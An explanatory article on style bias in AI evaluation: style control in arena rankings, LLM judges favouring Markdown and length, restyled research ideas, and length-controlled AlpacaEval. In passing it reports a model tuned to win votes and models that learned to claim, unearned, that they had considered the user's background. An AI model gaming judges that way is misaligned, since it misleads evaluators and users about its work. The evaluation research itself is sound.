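Suppose two models answer a question about a medicine, and the 600-token answer wins 55% of votes against the 400-token one. If the extra 200 tokens only repeat the question and compliment the user, adjusting the win rate to 50% improves the ranking. But the extra tokens might warn about a dangerous interaction with another drug, and the adjustment would then remove credit for useful information. The regression contains only the votes, the models' names and the style features, so it makes the same correction in both cases.

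In practice, both effects are probably present. If thoroughness is missing from the regression, the estimated weight of length is roughly

γ_estimated ≈ γ_length + γ_thoroughness × k

where k is how much thoroughness increases, on average, with each unit of z. With invented values of 0.2 for the weight of length itself, 1 for the weight of thoroughness and 0.8 for k, the estimate is 1, as in the earlier example. The adjustment then takes about 35 Elo points from the model that writes 600 tokens. Only 7 of those points came from a taste for length, and the other 28 came from more thorough answers.

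Such substitution happens in the real data. The weight of lists fell when length was added to the regression, because it had included some of the effect of length. The weight of length may likewise include some of the effect of thoroughness, and no published weight shows how much.

LMSYS itself warns that length and quality may be correlated in ways the regression does not cover. It gives the example of reasoning questions, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. It calls style control a first step and describes the analysis as observational. It also says that deciding which factors are confounders, and so should be removed, is partly a matter of interpretation. In 2024, it planned to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

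Such a trial could measure the effect of headings by showing random voters the same answer with or without them. But it would not show whether that effect should count in the rankings. If a heading helps someone find the right step in a long set of instructions, it makes the answer more useful. An experimenter would have to test separately whether headings help in this way, for example by timing how long readers take to find a particular fact.

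An answer doesn't get better by appearing on the left of the screen, so correcting for position removes only a distortion. It is less clear how to classify the advantage a model gets when the earlier answers came from the same company's models. In 2025, LMArena found that Gemini models did better when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. The new answer may have fitted the conversation better. But the advantage depended on which model happened to answer first, which is a good reason to exclude it from a general ranking.

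Whether to adjust a ranking for length and formatting depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chat assistant will read its answers as they appear, so useful formatting should probably count. Headings and a friendly tone don't matter to someone building software that extracts facts from the answers, so the adjusted ranking is a better guide for them, although it may penalise thorough models.

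### What the adjustment cannot reach

Style control can only remove the effects of features included in the regression. The 2024 version did not cover tone, and some models moved again when LMArena added it. Humour, flattery and a confident manner are not separate features in any of these published versions. A model could gain votes from each of them, and the regression would count much of the gain as the model's strength.

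Developers have a reason to look for such gains. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Sentiment control lowered that model's rank, but training a model on people's votes could also reinforce habits that nobody has thought to measure. Controlling for more features would catch some of these habits, but each new feature could also be a proxy for quality, as length may be.

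A single weight also hides differences between questions. Suppose the weight of length is 2 for requests for an explanation and −1 for requests for a single fact, and the two kinds are equally common. A regression with one shared weight would estimate about 0.5. That estimate is correct on average for a model that always writes 600 tokens against its opponent's 400, because the model gains 0.4 in log odds on explanations and loses 0.2 on facts, an average gain of 0.1.

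Now suppose a model writes 600 tokens to its opponent's 400 for explanations, but 400 to its opponent's 600 for facts. It gains 0.4 on explanations and 0.2 on facts, an average of 0.3, or about 52 Elo points. The shared weight subtracts 0.1 on explanations and adds 0.1 on facts, so the adjustments cancel and the whole gain counts as strength. That may be fair, since fitting the length to the question is a useful skill, but the adjusted score would still include a large effect of length.

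The most serious limit is that users may not notice when an answer is wrong, because people often ask a model about things they don't know. Scale acknowledges that users' choices may depend on style as well as factual accuracy. Its users were well educated (89% had gone to college or university), and most of their questions required no more than undergraduate knowledge. But a well-educated user still may not know whether a specific date or dosage is right.

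Suppose A gives a correct answer in 400 tokens, B gives a wrong one in 600, and voters can't tell which is correct. With the invented weight of 1, B wins 55% of the votes. Style control brings this to 50%, which removes B's advantage but gives A no credit for being right. The votes contain no information about correctness, so no adjustment for style can recover it.

It has to come from other evidence, such as tests with known answers or a record of whether the model's work succeeded. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking of agents that uses signals from real sessions as well as votes. One signal is how often a model's commands fail because of its own mistakes. Since October 2026, Arena has used a language model to decide which failures count.

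## Style bias in automated judges

Developers who can't wait for thousands of human votes often use an LLM judge instead. Style can sway its verdicts too, but the cause is easier to test because an experimenter can show the judge the same answer in two styles.

### One answer in two styles

The test applies paired rewriting to answers instead of prompts, for example by writing each answer once with headings and bullet points and once in plain paragraphs. The judge then says which is better or declares a tie. Since the content is the same, the right verdict is a tie, and any consistent preference is a bias:

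b = P(judge picks the formatted version) − P(judge picks the plain version)

Suppose a judge sees 50 such pairs in both orders, giving 100 verdicts. If it picks the formatted version 70 times and the plain one 20 times, and declares 10 ties, b is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Both orders are needed because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. If the formatted version always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 even if it had no preference about formatting. With both orders, it scores 1 on half the verdicts and −1 on the other half, which averages to 0.

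*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that LLM judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety.

### A preference for Markdown

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran this test on five judges. Only 100 of the dataset's 375 pairs test style, and these are 50 pairs, each shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every answer in Markdown and in plain prose. In the table, positive numbers mean a preference for Markdown, except in the last column, where they mean a preference for the longer of two answers with much the same content.

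| Judge | All subjects | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

With 50 questions, the standard error of an overall score is at most about 0.14. GPT-4o's score of 0.10 could therefore be due to chance, but the other four scores could not. Position had almost no effect (0.04 or less). Soumik calls style the dominant bias in every judge, although Llama's preference for length was slightly larger than its preference for Markdown.

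GPT-4o's score is low partly because its preferences in different subjects cancel out. It leaned towards Markdown in three of the five subjects and towards prose in the other two. Its preference averages 0.34 across the subjects if we ignore its direction. These figures are rough because each subject has only ten questions.

Markdown may also make a technical answer easier to read, in which case preferring it is not entirely a bias. Soumik and a volunteer therefore compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. This is too little evidence to say what readers in general prefer, but it suggests that the judges' choices were more uniform than people's.

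The length test helps separate the effects of length and content, which style control can't do. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers without adding facts, and separately cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one at least 88% of the time. Only the two Gemini models and Llama clearly preferred the padded answers, but 16 of the 50 expanded answers came out shorter than the originals, which weakens the test of padding.

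### Which remedies worked

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for Markdown most consistently. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. Claude's drop means that about ten of its 100 verdicts switched from Markdown to prose. Step-by-step reasoning also helped on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, and the other judges gained between 0 and 4 percentage points. But the same instruction made GPT-4o, which had shown no preference about length (−0.04), prefer longer answers (0.26).

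Judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differed changed the style scores by at most 0.06. The rule doesn't affect a judge that picks Markdown in both orders, because its verdicts agree. On LLMBar, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong.

Soumik's combined remedy had the judge compare answers in both orders, reason step by step and follow a five-part scoring guide. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on 400 comparisons, but Claude's style score also rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting.

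### Restyled research ideas

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how judges respond to rhetoric rather than formatting, using a benchmark called SciStyleBench. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from published machine-learning papers. Some versions were meant to change only the style, by making an idea wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or usefulness. Others removed substance, introduced a logical flaw or added detail, and a few combined weak content with impressive wording. Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

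The benchmark has three main measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a plain paraphrase. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge scores an idea above a version with less substance or a flaw.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a good idea in plain words beats a weak one in impressive words.

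The published formula for the index also subtracts the score of a version without rhetoric from both terms, but the two subtractions cancel out, so the index still includes any random variation in the scores. If repeated scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two scores would differ by about 0.56 points on average even if style had no effect, which is close to the study's average index of 0.566. Scoring a second paraphrase of each idea would show how much of the index is noise.

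The next table shows the results for four judges that received no background literature.

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance recognised (%) | Adversarial wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 0.78 | 86 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.31 | 51 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.35 | 2 | 1 |

Style affected the smaller Qwen model's scores more than the larger one's, but the smaller model was much better at recognising substance. Ties count as failures in both percentages, so a judge that rarely distinguishes ideas can score well below 50%.

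These percentages are less precise than the paper suggests. The paper gives a standard error of 0.0012 for the 86%, but that is the variance for 100 comparisons (0.86 × 0.14 / 100). The standard error is the square root of that, about 3.5 percentage points.

### How averages hide bias

A judge that gives every idea the same score has a perfect Style Bias Index. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to review papers, had a near-perfect index of 0.08 when it also received literature from the idea's field, but it never scored the better idea higher. Ji and colleagues therefore argue that the three measures are meaningful only together.

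Averaging over the five qualities also hides differences between them. Restyling changed clarity scores by 1.19 points on average and feasibility scores by 0.70, compared with 0.566 overall. Some of the change in clarity scores is legitimate, because clarity should depend on the writing. Feasibility scores should not change unless the new wording changed what was proposed.

The ranking can also change while the average score stays the same. If grand wording raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean doesn't move but many ideas change places. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style. Compared with the ranking of the plain versions, the membership of the top five changed by 4.6% and that of the top 30 by 15.9%. A laboratory that could test only 30 ideas would choose some of them by their wording, or by noise in the scores.

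### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

An evaluator can also leave the judge alone and correct its verdicts afterwards. AlpacaEval puts 805 instructions to a model and has a judge compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Models could raise their win rate by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

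P(m beats b on x) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, m is the model, b the baseline and x the instruction. The three parts are

- the difference in general ability (θ)
- the effect of length, where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how much length matters for this pair of models
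- the effect of the instruction, where γ is its difficulty and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects each model.

The tanh function levels off. One standard deviation of extra length counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as almost 1, so a model gains little from making a very long answer even longer.

To get the adjusted win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the probabilities over all instructions. Suppose a model and the baseline are equally able, φ is 0.6, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. If the instruction term is +1 for half the instructions and −1 for the other half, the model wins about 81% of the first half and 37% of the second, an average of 59%. Without the length term, the figures are 73% and 27%, an average of 50%.

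Without the instruction term, the regression could attribute a model's wins to length if the model writes long answers mostly on the instructions it handles best.

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena had not yet introduced style control when the correction appeared, so the increase shows closer agreement with unadjusted votes, not with correctness.

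The method has the same weakness as style control, because a longer answer can contain more content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) splits win rates into a component that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and one that does, the amount of information. It recommends comparing a model's answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids rewarding padding but still gives no credit for useful extra length.

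Researchers went on to use length control outside AlpacaEval. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied a version without the instruction term to tests of personalised answers, where it barely changed the win rates. A model that averaged 995 tokens went from 51.7% to 51.8%, and one that averaged 409 went from 58.9% to 59.5%. Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary reward training taught models to end their answers by claiming to have considered the user's background. Such a claim can raise a judge's score while adding few words, so controlling for length would not remove its effect.

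### A judge with a reference answer

Some evaluations find only a weak link between style and scores. Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, used gpt-oss-20B to score open-ended answers about polymers from 1 to 7. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.11, 0.03 and 0.15 for the three models whose answers they checked. Even at 0.15, length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

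A low correlation doesn't prove that the judge ignores length. If the longer answers were worse and the judge favoured length, the two effects could cancel out. A straight-line correlation also misses a rise followed by a fall. For one model, answers with the lowest score averaged 5 words, those with a score of 6 averaged 72, and those with the top score averaged 37. Mohanty and colleagues did not rewrite the same answers at different lengths, which would show whether length itself affects the score.

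Their judge had the correct answer and a scoring guide that defined every point on the scale and gave examples. The study can't separate the effects of the two, but other evidence suggests that a guide alone is not enough to prevent style bias. Ji and colleagues' judges scored five named qualities and were still sensitive to style. In Soumik's study, Claude's preference for Markdown was 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.73 when Soumik added a scoring guide and showed the answers in both orders. Using both orders made little difference by itself, so the guide may have restored the bias, perhaps because one of its five criteria was clarity.

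The reference answer is therefore the more likely explanation, because it gives the judge something specific to look for. To test this, an experimenter could run the same judge with the guide alone, the reference answer alone, both, and neither.

Even with a reference answer, the polymer judge was more reliable for some models than for others. On questions from other benchmarks, scored on a five-point scale, experts rated GPT-4o's answers 1.14 points lower than the judge did, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only 0.01 points lower. GPT-4o's style may have inflated its scores, or the judge may simply have missed more of its errors.

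### Grading correctness apart from style

**Exact-answer scoring** is the least affected by style. Mohanty and colleagues required an exact match for counting questions and measured the average error for numerical ones. Impressive wording can't raise the score, although an unexpected layout can lower it. The method also doesn't assess the explanation, and three of the benchmark's six categories contain open-ended questions.

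Counting the words an open-ended answer shares with a reference answer doesn't solve this, because it rewards similar phrasing. On questions about polymer concepts, GPT-5.4 and the chemistry model LlaSMol had the same word-overlap score (0.17), but the judge gave them 6.38 and 3.68 out of 7.

**Checking claims one by one** works for longer answers. A grader splits the answer into separate statements, checks each one, and counts how many required points are missing. The grader needs both measures because an accurate answer can leave out most of the required points. If a complete answer needs ten facts, an answer that states four and gets them all right is 100% accurate but covers only 40% of the facts. An answer that states nine and gets eight right is 89% accurate but covers 80%.

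Mohanty and colleagues used a similar method to examine a model's reasoning. On conceptual questions, 93% of the steps the model gave were correct, but it gave only 47% of the steps needed.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose the connections between them. "The patients took the drug" and "the patients recovered" can both be true even if "the patients recovered because they took the drug" is false, so the grader has to keep the causal claim as a separate item. A language model usually does the splitting and checking, and it can make mistakes too.

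**Rewriting every answer into one style** keeps each argument whole. Soumik recommends this for formatting but did not test it. A simple program can remove headings and bold type without changing the words, but it also removes tables and lists that helped the reader. Removing rhetoric requires a language model, which might also correct an error or drop a condition. People checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' versions without rhetoric and found that 38 preserved the substance. Changing the substance of one answer in 20 could matter when two models are close. The choice of style also matters, since Ji and colleagues' rankings changed even when they restyled every idea the same way.

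**Instructing the judge** to allow for style is the easiest method and the least dependable. When Ji and colleagues prompted four general-purpose judges to consider the influence of style, the average index stayed about the same (0.566 before and 0.581 after). With this prompt but no background literature, DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to style, but its recognition of substance fell from 76% to 48%.

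More specific instructions can make judges overcorrect for style. When another language model described the style of each idea and told the judge how to allow for it, plain good ideas beat weak impressive ones 85% of the time, up from 55%. But the Style Bias Index rose to 0.999, perhaps because the judges started penalising style. A small model trained to write these descriptions did better, with an index of 0.501 and plain good ideas winning 90% of the time. It presumably learned from the same kinds of rewriting that the benchmark uses, so it may work less well on rhetoric it has not seen.

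### When confidence is part of the content

All these methods rely on a grader being able to tell style from content. A grader can usually separate formatting from content, but confidence is harder to separate because "this treatment may work" and "this treatment works" are different claims.

Suppose the evidence gives the treatment a 70% chance of working. One answer says it "probably" works, which a reader takes to mean 70%, and another says it "certainly" works, which the reader takes to mean 99%. If we score each answer by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't), the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for the cautious answer and 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29 for the confident one. A rewrite that removed "probably" would erase the cautious answer's advantage in accuracy.

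SciStyleBench treats its overconfident versions as changes of style. In the human check, 37 of 40 preserved the scientific substance. The checkers' definition of substance covered the research question, method, variables and similar elements, but not how certain the claims were, so a version could pass the check while making stronger claims than the original. If a judge reasonably marked that version down for overclaiming, the Style Bias Index would count the lower score as bias. Stressing an idea's novelty or usefulness raises the same problem, because a claim such as "the first method to do this" can be false.

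Some hedges express uncertainty about a claim, while others are only polite, like the "may" in "it may be worth noting that Canberra is the capital". To tell them apart, an experimenter could show the versions with and without the hedge to separate groups of readers and ask how likely the claim is to be true, judging only by the text. If both groups give the same probability, removing the hedge probably didn't change the claim. If their answers differ, the pair can't be used to test for style bias.

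A grader that checks claims one by one can record each claim's stated confidence instead of deleting it. It takes many claims to tell whether that confidence is justified, because a single claim made with 70% confidence can turn out true or false even if 70% was the right figure.
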